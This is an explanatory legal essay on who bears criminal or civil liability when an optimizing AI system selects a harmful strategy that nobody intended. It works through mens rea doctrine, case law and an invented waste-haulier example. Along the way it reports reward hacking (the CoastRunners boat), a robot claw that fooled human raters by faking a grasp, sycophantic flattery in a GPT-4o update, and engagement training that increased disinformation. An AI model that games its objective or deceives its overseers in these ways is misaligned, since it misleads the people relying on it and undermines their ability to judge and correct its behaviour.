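# Legal responsibility for harm that an optimizing system selected and no one intended

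## How optimization can select a harmful act, and the legal terms needed to judge it

An optimizer is a computer system that searches for, or learns, the behaviour that scores best on a given measure, called its objective. The objective might be profit, cost, the time users spend in an app or the score on a test. Companies use optimizers to set prices, trade shares, choose suppliers and train chatbots. In most of these uses, people supply the objective but don't specify in advance what the system should do in each situation. The pattern of behaviour the system settles on is called its strategy.

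Sometimes the strategy that scores best is harmful, or would be a crime if a person had chosen it. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between sellers, and in 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions themselves) broke into other companies' computers. Such harm is difficult for the law because many crimes require proof that somebody intended the harm or knew of it, and here nobody may have done so. Other legal rules require only that somebody ran a serious risk, that somebody was careless, or that the harm arose from somebody's business. Which rule fits depends a good deal on how the strategy came about and who could have stopped it.

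### How an optimizer arrives at a strategy

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is the clearest example of this process. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers, gives the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. Its programmers assign a positive number to actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and a negative number to breaking it. The robot tries different actions, and the training software adjusts it so that those that led to a high total become more likely. After enough rounds, the robot has a rule, called a policy, that links each situation to an action. Other optimizers work differently (some generate many candidate solutions and keep the best), but they too have an objective, a space of possible behaviour, feedback, and a procedure for moving towards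 a higher score.

The programmers' intentions are not part of that loop. The policy optimizes the reward they implemented, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That reward can differ greatly from what they wanted. For example, a robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cupboards. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when a system scores well in a way its makers did not want.

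The best-known case is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which researchers used the game's points as the reward and assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The trained system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The fault in this case was in the score, which rewarded hitting targets rather than finishing. In other cases the score is reasonable, but the environment contains a bug or lacks a barrier that everyone assumed was there, and the system uses that flaw to avoid doing the task as intended.

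Having a person judge the system's behavior does not necessarily help. Dharna and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people watched video of a robot claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Nobody had taught the system to deceive, but an observer would call the same act deceit if a person did it.

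Designers usually know that their score is a proxy for the real goal. The goal may be too rare to learn from or too hard to write down, so they measure something related to it. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is well known in the field. A developer can therefore seldom claim not to know that gaming happens, though it may truthfully say that it did not foresee the form it took.

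### A documented case: the flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, rating them on several reward signals (whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it) and adjusting the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for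 flattery, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a well-documented form of specification gaming in systems already in use, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

Training for commercial objectives can also produce harmful behaviour. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. After training for engagement, one model won about 57.5 percent of its contests against its earlier version, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Harmful behaviour appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The second model misdescribed products more often after training for sales, but its social media posts contained less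 disinformation than before. Because language models played the human audiences, the figures illustrate a possible mechanism but are a poor guide to how often it operates in real markets.

### Where people still decide

People made choices throughout the process that produced the flattering answers, though no person wrote them. The table lists seven points where people make such choices in almost any project of this kind, using OpenAI's account as an example.

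| Point | What people decide | In the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What to reward, and how heavily | OpenAI added a signal from users' ratings |
| Constraints | What to rule out or penalise, whatever it scores | Written rules discouraged sycophancy, but the signal restraining it grew weaker |
| Training | Which data and changes to use, and in what combination | Staff combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone |
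| Testing | Which harms to look for | No pre-launch test tracked sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk |
| Deployment | Whether to release, and on what evidence | Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off; OpenAI launched on good results from users |
| Monitoring | What to watch after release | Staff watched early use and feedback for two days |
| After discovery | Whether to stop, correct or carry on | OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday |

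OpenAI was both developer and deployer here, since it built the system and put it to use. Often these are different firms, and suppliers and contractors are involved too. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, describes the resulting "problem of many hands", in which so many people and departments shape a system that a court may struggle to identify the mistake that mattered. Companies posed this difficulty long before AI, but in her view AI adds unpredictability, which can break the link between one person's conduct and the harm.

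Cases can be sorted by what people had in mind about the harmful strategy. They may have designed it, in which case the system is a tool. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that an owner who means an algorithm to commit a crime is guilty in the same way as anyone who uses a tool to commit one. They may instead have foreseen and tolerated the strategy, which means that nobody asked for the behaviour but somebody realised that the system was doing it, or might, and let it run. Or they may not have foreseen it. Ashton uses the term "hard AI crime", borrowed from the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, for conduct that a system learned without instruction and that would be criminal if a person did it with the required state of mind. He worries about a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no one is criminally responsible.

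An unforeseen strategy can become a tolerated one within days if the developer learns of it and leaves it in place. OpenAI knew by the Sunday after launch that its model was misbehaving, so if it had kept the update, it could no longer have called the flattery unforeseen. Foresight also comes in degrees. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time without expecting this episode, and Sachoulidou reports that some scholars doubt that a general awareness that a system might do damage is enough to establish intent.

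### The legal terms

A crime ordinarily has two parts, a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a report for the US Congress, cites scholars who date the Latin maxim behind this rule to about a thousand years ago. The act may be an omission, but under section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code* an omission counts only if the offence is defined to include it or the law imposes a duty to act. This limit matters for a manager who merely leaves a system running.

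The Code is a template that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars, produced in 1962 for states to adopt. Many did, in whole or part. Congress did not, and federal statutes use dozens of mental-state terms, often undefined, but federal courts still consult the Code. Justice Kagan relied on its definitions in her plurality opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021), as The ALI Adviser records. Section 2.02 sets out four levels of fault:

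- Purpose: the person's conscious object is to act in a certain way or to bring about a result. Success need not be likely. Ashton cites the assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss; if he hits, he still killed on purpose.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that a fact exists, or that a result is practically certain. Someone who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance may have no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die.
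- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Doing so must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. He must have noticed the risk.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not. Under the Code this failure too must be a gross departure from reasonable care, which is more than an ordinary slip.

Prosecutors may have to prove different mental states for different parts of one offence. For example, they might have to prove that a defendant knew what he was transporting, but only that he was reckless about where it went. Where an offence names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one.

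Criminal and civil liability have different purposes and standards of proof. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment for a wrong against society and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, one party, sometimes a regulator, usually seeks compensation or an order and need only show that its claim is more likely true than not. US lawyers call this standard preponderance of the evidence, and Australian lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. The same facts can therefore lead to acquittal in a criminal case and liability in a civil one. LSU Law Center's *Standard of Proof* gives the example of O.J. Simpson, whom a criminal jury acquitted of two killings and a civil jury later held liable for them.

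Under strict liability, a prosecutor or claimant must prove the act or the harm, but not intent, knowledge or carelessness. In criminal law it applies mainly to regulatory or "public welfare" offences, such as breaking some rules on dangerous goods. The Code limits it to minor violations and to offences under other statutes whose legislators plainly meant to impose it.

Attribution rules determine when a person's acts or state of mind count as the company's. Foster explains that under US federal law, an employee's guilty mind counts as the company's if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the act broke company policy. The Code is narrower and, for most crimes, requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

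### An invented example: the waste haulier

In this invented example, a waste haulier handles 1,000 loads a year and trains a system to choose disposal contractors at the lowest cost. Its managers set no other goal. Contractors who dump the waste untreated can quote less than honest ones, so choosing them improves the system's score, and it sends them more work. The haulier pays them $55 a tonne instead of the $90 it paid before, although no one can lawfully treat this waste for less than $70. The contractors dump forty loads, and each costs $5,000 to clean up, or $200,000 in all. A load would have to weigh more than 140 tonnes, several times what a lorry carries, for the saving of $35 a tonne to cover its clean-up. Dumping improves the system's score only because the objective leaves out the cost of clean-up.

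The facts come in three versions:

- Version A: nobody at the haulier compares the rate with the lawful minimum.
- Version B: an analyst reports the gap to the manager, who does nothing.
- Version C: the manager learns of the dumping itself and leaves the system running.

No one tells the system to use illegal dumpers in any of the three versions. The contractors are guilty of dumping in the ordinary way, but it is harder to say what the haulier and its manager have done. A single constraint, refusing any quote below $70, would have blocked the strategy in all three versions.

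The market in the example is realistic. Respondents to the English *National waste crime survey 2025 results and findings* estimated that a fifth of all waste may be illegally managed, and the survey describes lawful operators losing business to criminals who charge below the market rate. Courts have also considered suspicious prices. In *United States v. Hayes International Corporation*, Judge Kravitch (1986) restored the convictions of an Alabama aircraft refurbisher and of Beasley, the employee in charge of its hazardous waste. Beasley had let a fuel recycler take away paint and solvents for free as part of a sale of jet fuel, and officials later found about 600 drums at seven illegal sites. The prosecution had to prove he knew that the recycler had no permit, but a jury could infer this from an unusual price, among other circumstances. Those other circumstances included that the recycler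 had tried the paint waste and asked to be rid of it, and that Beasley had ignored his company's written procedure. Beasley had also made the deal himself, whereas in version A of the haulier's case the system chose the contractors and no one had compared the price with the cost of lawful treatment.

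## Intention, knowledge and deliberate ignorance

The most serious crimes require intention or knowledge, which must be a person's rather than an optimizer's. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends changes in the law, notes in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. A prosecutor must therefore prove what a designer, manager or user intended or knew.

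### Intention

Direct intention means purpose. A trader who commissions a program in order to mislead the market has direct intention, however complicated the program is. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, describes Michael Coscia's conviction for spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them before execution). The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

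A programmer who writes a general-purpose tool that others misuse is at the other extreme. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in a speech in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets, but added that the law is technology neutral. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers, quotes the speech.

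In most of the cases that matter here, the system's owner wants profit and the harm is a by-product. English lawyers speak of oblique intention when a person did not aim at a result but saw that it was virtually certain to follow. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if Woollin had realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. A jury may find intention in such a case only if serious harm was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention,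 and the defendant appreciated that it was.

English judges had tried lower thresholds. In *Hyam* (1975) the Lords upheld, by three to two, the murder conviction of a woman who had burnt down her rival's house and killed the children inside, but the three judges in the majority gave three different tests, ranging from a serious risk to a high probability. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, accepted that under the stricter test a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction because he did not foresee that death as virtually certain, though he could still be guilty of manslaughter. Lord Steyn also said that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law, so the test for murder does not automatically apply to fraud or market manipulation.

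The *Model Penal Code*, by contrast, classes such foresight as knowledge, which makes a difference only when an offence requires purpose.

Optimizers raise a further problem because they act thousands of times. Suppose a manager learns that a system's strategy leads to illegal dumping in 4 percent of loads, as in the haulage example. Dumping is unlikely for any one load. But over 100 loads, if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one dumping is 1 − 0.96<sup>100</sup>, or about 98 percent, and over a year's 1,000 loads it is nearly 100 percent. Whether the manager foresaw a virtual certainty then depends on whether the charge concerns one load or the whole year. The House of Lords did not settle this point in *Woollin*, which involved a single act and a single victim. A prosecutor would have a stronger case with an offence that depends on an existing fact, such as whether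 a contractor has a permit.

### Knowledge

*AI and the Law* illustrates how hard knowledge can be to prove with the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products bring in more agreements, and it sends them without anyone checking. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is an offence to induce people to enter certain agreements by making a statement that one knows to be false, or by being reckless about its truth. The employees know that the system is writing to investors but not that any particular statement is false, and the relevant knowledge is theirs, not the system's. Judges in Singapore likewise looked to what the programmer knew in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades.

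This defence is fragile, however, because employees could learn what the system is doing from one well-founded investor complaint or one check of a sample of messages. A dishonest company therefore has a reason not to investigate.

### Wilful blindness

The doctrine of wilful blindness applies to people who deliberately avoid learning the facts. The US Supreme Court set out its modern form in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there, copied everything but its cosmetic features and supplied the copies to an American retailer. It also hired a lawyer to check for patent infringement. He found no patent that the product infringed, but Pentalpha had not told him that it was a copy.

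This was a civil case, but the patent claim required knowledge, and the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. Justice Alito's opinion gives two requirements:

1. The defendant personally thought it highly probable that the fact was true.
2. The defendant deliberately did something to keep from finding out.

The lower court had applied a weaker test, under which "deliberate indifference" to a known risk was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk is less than a high probability, and indifference requires no active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost. Its chief executive held US patents himself and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding the information from the lawyer except so that the company could later claim plausible deniability.

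A company could act similarly with an optimizer if it believed that its sales system was probably making false claims to customers, and then switched off the logs or removed the test that would reveal them. A company that has never considered the possibility does not meet the first requirement, and one that suspects it but never gets round to testing may not meet the second.

Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute just because two states of mind seem equally blameworthy. Someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. He also thought the doctrine largely unnecessary, because efforts to avoid evidence often help show that a person already knew. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as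 knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. This definition does not mention deliberate avoidance, so it is easier for a prosecutor to satisfy.

### Trained in January, harmful in June

Criminal guilt depends on what the defendant had in mind at the time of the act, according to Just Security. Learning something later does not make an earlier act guilty. If someone trains a system in January and it causes harm in June, the legal consequences depend on what people knew and when.

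If the developer built the system in order to cause the harm, the delay before the harm occurred makes no difference. He already had that intention when he trained the system in January, and only the result came later, as with a bomb on a timer. If he had no idea that it would cause harm, training it was an innocent act, and what he learns in July doesn't change that.

More likely, the deployer discovers the harm while the system is running and keeps using it. Continuing to use it is a new choice, as is each contract renewal or payment based on its output, and the deployer now makes these choices knowing of the harm. Two English cases support this view. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a motorist drove onto a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move. The court treated his staying there as part of a continuing act, which became an assault once he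 formed the intention. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and so had a duty to do what he could about it once he noticed.

The new act covers only the harm that follows it. If the manager in the haulage example finds out after 25 of the 40 loads have gone to illegal sites, his knowledge covers only the last 15, which cost $75,000 of the $200,000 to clean up. A developer that hosts a system can switch it off and so makes a choice by leaving it on, but one that sold a copy months ago may be doing nothing that counts as a new act. A prosecutor would then need to find a legal duty to warn customers or recall the product.

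### Committing a crime through an unknowing instrument

If a man gives a nurse poison and tells her it is medicine, and she gives it to the patient, English law treats him as the killer and her as innocent, under a doctrine called innocent agency. AI agents can now add a person to the chain in a similar way. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes a paper by Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, on agents that hire people for physical tasks such as deliveries. A courier who does not know what is in the parcel is in the nurse's position.

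A computer program is legally a tool and not an innocent agent, but someone who wants a crime and uses a program to commit it is still responsible as if he had done it himself. He must have the guilty mind, however. Under section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person who causes an innocent person's conduct is responsible for it only if he has the state of mind that the offence requires. If a user asks a program to do something lawful and it breaks the law on its own, its conduct may be traceable to the user, but the user had no criminal intention.

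A prosecutor also cannot avoid this problem by treating the user as the system's accomplice. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) explains that an accomplice is someone who intentionally encourages or assists a crime that another person, the principal, commits. A system without legal personality therefore cannot be the principal.

### Bathaee's argument from opacity

Bathaee, a lawyer with a degree in computer science, argued in 2018 that learning systems would make tests of intention and causation fail on a large scale. Courts usually infer intention from what people do, write and say. With older software, courts could also read the program's instructions. They could learn a good deal about an author's plans from a program designed to break into computers, for example. A neural network has no such instructions setting out its strategy. What it has learned is spread over thousands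 of connected units, and even its designers may be unable to predict or explain what it does.

Bathaee's main example is a trading system. Its designer gives it market data, news feeds and a Twitter account, and tells it to maximise profit. It learns to place orders and quickly withdraw some of them, and to repost news before and after it trades. When the price of a share it often trades collapses, the system makes money and investors sue for fraud. The designer replies that he asked only for profit and never designed the system to use Twitter in this way. Bathaee thinks that if liability requires intent to distort the market, there will almost never be liability, because failing to forbid the behaviour was at most careless.

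Opacity also causes trouble when the law examines someone's reasons. Bathaee imagines a bank that uses AI to value houses and publishes the valuations when it sells mortgage-backed securities. US courts treat valuations as opinions, and an investor who claims that one was false must show that the bank did not believe it. The bank can say it sincerely trusted a carefully built system. An investor who suspects that the system ignored the size of the houses has no way to find out.

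The severity of the problem depends on the system. Bathaee distinguishes "strong" black boxes, in which nobody can tell even afterwards which information mattered, from "weak" ones, which experts can probe to roughly rank the factors by importance. Such a ranking helps a little but does not reveal an overall strategy.

Causation tests can fail for a related reason. Many ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did, and a designer can say that nobody could have foreseen what the system would learn. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Where AI only assists a human decision, the ordinary tests would largely still work. Where it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, how its makers or users constrained it and how closely they watched it. He rejects general strict liability because people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee.

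### How far the argument goes

People can usually see what an opaque system does, even when they cannot tell why it does it. The designer in Bathaee's own example can see the withdrawn orders and the reposted news in his records without understanding the network. The argument from opacity is therefore strongest for the first occurrence and weakens as the records accumulate.

Courts can also examine the choices people made about the system. A designer who rewards a trading system for moving prices, rather than for making a profit, has nearly put an unlawful purpose in writing. A profit objective is much weaker evidence of intent, since honest companies have one too, but test results can show what a company knew. If a company's own tests matched El and Zou's result for engagement training and it released the model anyway, it would have done so knowing that about one post in twenty contained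 disinformation.

Later conduct is often the best evidence, but it may prove knowledge without proving purpose. A Just Security guide compares two US prosecutions. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. In the other case, prosecutors said FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But FedEx treated the pharmacies like any other customers, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial without saying why. The guide concludes that knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough to make someone an accomplice. A company that merely tolerates its optimizer's strategy looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

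Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further and deny that there is an impasse. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a person's actual mental state, since courts routinely infer it or impute it from one person to another. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals under existing rules. This is a good answer for contracts and much of civil law, but a less complete one for crimes that require purpose or knowledge, because even if the conduct is attributed to a manager, the prosecutor must still prove the manager's state of mind.

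The causation argument is weaker, at least for negligence. *AI and the Law* considers a household robot that injures a baby for reasons nobody can establish. Under English law, the robot's makers can be liable without having foreseen the exact mechanism, which weakens any argument that the accident was unforeseeable. They could foresee that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child, but they may still avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable precautions.

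In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) offer a useful way to sort the cases that remain after these replies. They call harm reducible if it can be traced to the culpable conduct of particular people, and irreducible if it cannot. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that two artists showed running at an exhibition in Switzerland. It received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, and in 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. That case is fairly straightforward, since people chose the marketplace and supplied the money. They then imagine a version that buys necessities for student rooms, learns from the internet that some people have a broad idea of necessities, and buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

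In irreducible cases, either nobody behaved culpably, or somebody may have but so many people contributed that it is impractical to trace the harm to them. The second kind of case is partly a problem of evidence, which better records could reduce. Abbott and Sarch believe a real gap remains, but they reject punishing the system itself and prefer modest changes to the criminal law and perhaps wider civil liability. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, also expect prosecutors to struggle to find a culpable person when an AI agent misbehaves. Some of these gaps may be acceptable. *AI and the Law* points out that plenty of harm already leads to no conviction, and that the law needs reform only if the result is unsatisfactory.

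### The haulier's manager

In version C of the haulage example, the manager learns of the dumping and leaves the system running. From that day he acts with knowledge, which is enough for offences that require knowledge, such as the English offence of knowingly permitting an unlawful deposit of waste under section 33 of the Environmental Protection Act 1990. Knowledge was also enough in the *Hayes* case.

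It would be harder to convict the manager as the contractors' accomplice. He wants cheap disposal and might be glad if it were lawful. *Artificial Guilt?* says a US prosecutor would have to show that he acted with the purpose of helping the crime succeed. English law also requires intention. According to the Law Commission, the Supreme Court ruled in *Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing another person's crime is evidence of intending it, but is not the same as intending it. A jury might infer intention if he kept sending loads to people he knew would dump them.

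Version B is a closer case. The manager has only the analyst's report that the haulier's rate is too low for lawful treatment, and he does nothing about it. If he read and understood the report, he probably meets the first requirement of *Global-Tech*, though he might say he thought the price was a temporary discount. The second requirement is harder to meet, because he has not obviously done anything to avoid learning the truth. It would be different if he had told the analyst to stop comparing prices, or had asked a lawyer to approve the contracts without mentioning the rate.

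A prosecutor would have other arguments against him. Before 2011, some federal appeals courts described wilful blindness more loosely, and one spoke of a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate" strong signs of crime. A prosecutor could also argue that consciously deciding not to make a phone call is a deliberate action. Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability would be enough unless he believed that the contractors were honest. A jury might also infer from the price and the report that he knew, as the court in *Hayes* allowed. If these arguments fail, his failure to inquire shows at most that he noticed a serious risk and ignored it.

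## Recklessness and criminal negligence when the exact harm was not foreseen

A person who notices a serious risk and ignores it may be reckless, and recklessness is enough for many crimes, including manslaughter and criminal damage. Recklessness matters particularly for optimizers because developers nearly always know that some unwanted strategy is possible, though they can rarely foresee a particular harmful one.

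### The parts of recklessness

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk and doing so grossly departs from proper conduct. He does not have to agree that the risk was unjustifiable. Simons (2003), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, finds this fairly clear from the Code's official commentary, though not from its text. A developer who sincerely thinks that innovation justifies a 10 percent chance of ruining his customers can therefore still be reckless.

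The Code does not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial. There may be a fixed minimum probability, which Simons puts at 5 percent for illustration, or the minimum may fall as the possible harm gets worse or the excuse for risking it gets weaker. The Supreme Court of Colorado took the severity of the harm into account in *People v. Hall* (2000). It reasoned that someone who points a revolver holding one bullet at another person's head and pulls the trigger creates a substantial risk of death, although the chance of death is at most one in six. A high chance of a very minor harm probably would not count. The choice of test matters for systems that seldom cause harm but act very often. With a fixed minimum of 5 percent, a manager who knows that 4 percent of loads end up at illegal sites would not be reckless about any single load, even though dumping is almost certain over a year.

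Whether a risk is justified depends on why the defendant took it. The official commentary on Hawaii's penal code, which follows the Model Penal Code here, gives surgery as an example of a substantial risk that someone may run for a proper purpose. A hospital could justify using an imperfect diagnostic system if patients would do worse without it. It is harder to justify a risk that a simple price floor would remove.

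Taking precautions can also be a defence. In *People v. Reagan* (1999), employers had consulted city officials about a dangerous pressurised water pipe and warned their workers to avoid it. New York's highest court held that the employers had not disregarded the risk. A developer with a serious testing programme could argue the same if it had tested for the harm in question.

Courts disagree about whether people are reckless when they notice a risk but wrongly dismiss it as tiny, as a developer might after retraining a system that had misbehaved. Simons describes a New York defendant who killed a man by putting three knives and a hatchet into his chest, believing that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab them harmlessly. The state's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to convict him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter, because jurors might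 have found that he had not perceived the risk. A Texas court upheld a verdict of reckless manslaughter after a fatal contest to see who could draw a weapon faster, and apparently considered it irrelevant whether the defendant had thought the game safe.

English law has a simpler test, from *R v G & R* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit newspapers outside a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. Under an earlier decision, *Caldwell* (1982), a person could be reckless without having thought about an obvious risk. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the boys' convictions. The High Court of Australia summarises the decision as making foresight essential and rejecting a test that made no allowance for a defendant's youth or lack of mental capacity.

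A defendant is now reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to him. The same test applies to a circumstance, such as a contractor's lack of a permit. The risk does not have to be substantial, so a developer who knows of a small risk may be reckless if he has no good reason to take it. Australian federal law, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission sets it out, does require awareness of a substantial risk.

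| | Recklessness (Model Penal Code) | Recklessness (*R v G*) | Criminal negligence (Model Penal Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Defendant was aware of the risk | Defendant was aware of the risk | Defendant should have been aware of it |
| Size of risk | Substantial | No minimum | Substantial |
| Justification | Unjustifiable | Unreasonable to take | Unjustifiable |
| Departure from proper conduct | Gross | No separate requirement | Gross |

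### Criminal negligence

Criminal negligence applies to people who never noticed the risk. Many lawyers are uneasy about punishing people for this, so the Code and many US states require more than the ordinary carelessness that leads to civil liability, as Open Casebook explains.

Awareness is not always a good guide to blame, however. Simons cites George Fletcher's comparison of two car manufacturers, one that never investigates whether its cars are safe and another that investigates but strikes the wrong balance between cost and safety. Only the second is aware of the risk, yet Fletcher considers the first more culpable. A company that never tests its optimizer could likewise be more culpable than one that tests it but strikes the wrong balance. Greenberg, by contrast, defends using awareness to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

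Negligence is enough for relatively few crimes, such as negligent homicide. Carelessness alone is not enough for many other offences, including fraud. In England, a person commits fraud by false representation only if he is dishonest and knows that what he says is, or might be, untrue. US federal prosecutors must prove an intent to defraud. If a company's sales system misleads customers and nobody at the company suspects it, the staff have not committed fraud, however careless they were.

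Failing to check for a danger can help a defendant avoid conviction. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist did not properly examine the inside of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, and he later died of a condition that the examination would probably have revealed. The English Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by doing her job properly. A developer who skipped a safety test could make a similar argument if his system killed someone.

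### How specifically someone must foresee the harm

It is unclear whether a developer who knows in general that optimizers can find unwanted strategies is aware, in the legal sense, of the risk that later materialises.

One argument is that foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough for liability, because only the details come as a surprise. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) makes a similar argument about lawyers who file documents containing material that an AI system made up. Fabrication can result from how such systems work, so the paper treats it as a foreseeable engineering risk. But the paper deals with professional duties, and asking what a lawyer ought to foresee is closer to a test for negligence than for recklessness.

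Some criminal courts have accepted a fairly general awareness of risk as enough for recklessness. A Texas court upheld the reckless manslaughter conviction of a driver who had been speeding in the wrong lane near the crest of a hill, although she had not seen the vehicle she hit. In *People v. Deskins* (1996), the Supreme Court of Colorado found enough evidence of reckless child abuse against a drunk driver who hit a car carrying children. He had not known that they were there, but the court held that he had disregarded the risk that any car on the road might have children in it.

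Simons points out that if knowing of a general risk is enough for recklessness, most careless drivers are reckless, since anyone who talks on the phone while driving knows that distraction causes accidents. The same reasoning would treat every developer of a learning system as aware of the risk of whatever it later did, because they have all heard of reward hacking.

The prosecutor would still have to prove that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable and that the defendant grossly departed from the expected standard of conduct, so not every deployment would be reckless. But if everyone who deploys such a system is automatically treated as aware of the risk, the main question at trial would be whether the deployment was reasonable, and little would distinguish recklessness from negligence.

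The size of a risk also depends on how one describes it. Suppose that, of 100 similar sales systems, 40 will game their score in some way, 5 will deceive customers and 1 will deceive them about safety. The developer of such a system has taken a risk of 40, 5 or 1 percent, depending on the description. The Code's wording helps to choose the description, because it requires the defendant to have disregarded a risk that a "material element" of the offence exists or will result. Gaming a score is not an element of any ordinary crime, but a death or a false statement may be. On this reading, a developer must foresee the type of harm that the offence prohibits, but not the strategy that leads to it. *Deskins* fits this reading, since the driver was aware of the danger to children in general.

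Kimberly Ferzan, whose work Simons discusses, would relax the requirement slightly. She thinks that someone who runs a red light while thinking only "this is dangerous" can be reckless, even if the reason is only at the back of her mind. Her approach would cover an engineer who considers a release dangerous and could say why if asked, but not one who had never considered that kind of harm. Stark (2019) adds in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness* that the defendant's belief in the risk must normally be reasonable. An employee with a groundless fear that every chatbot will sabotage the power grid would not be reckless for helping to release one.

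Earlier incidents are often the best evidence that someone foresaw a type of harm. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before. Under pressure to achieve results, he lets it operate on its own, and it strikes a school. He does not foresee that it will attack this school, but he knows it makes this kind of mistake. Coco thinks he could be guilty of a war crime where the applicable law requires only recklessness, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

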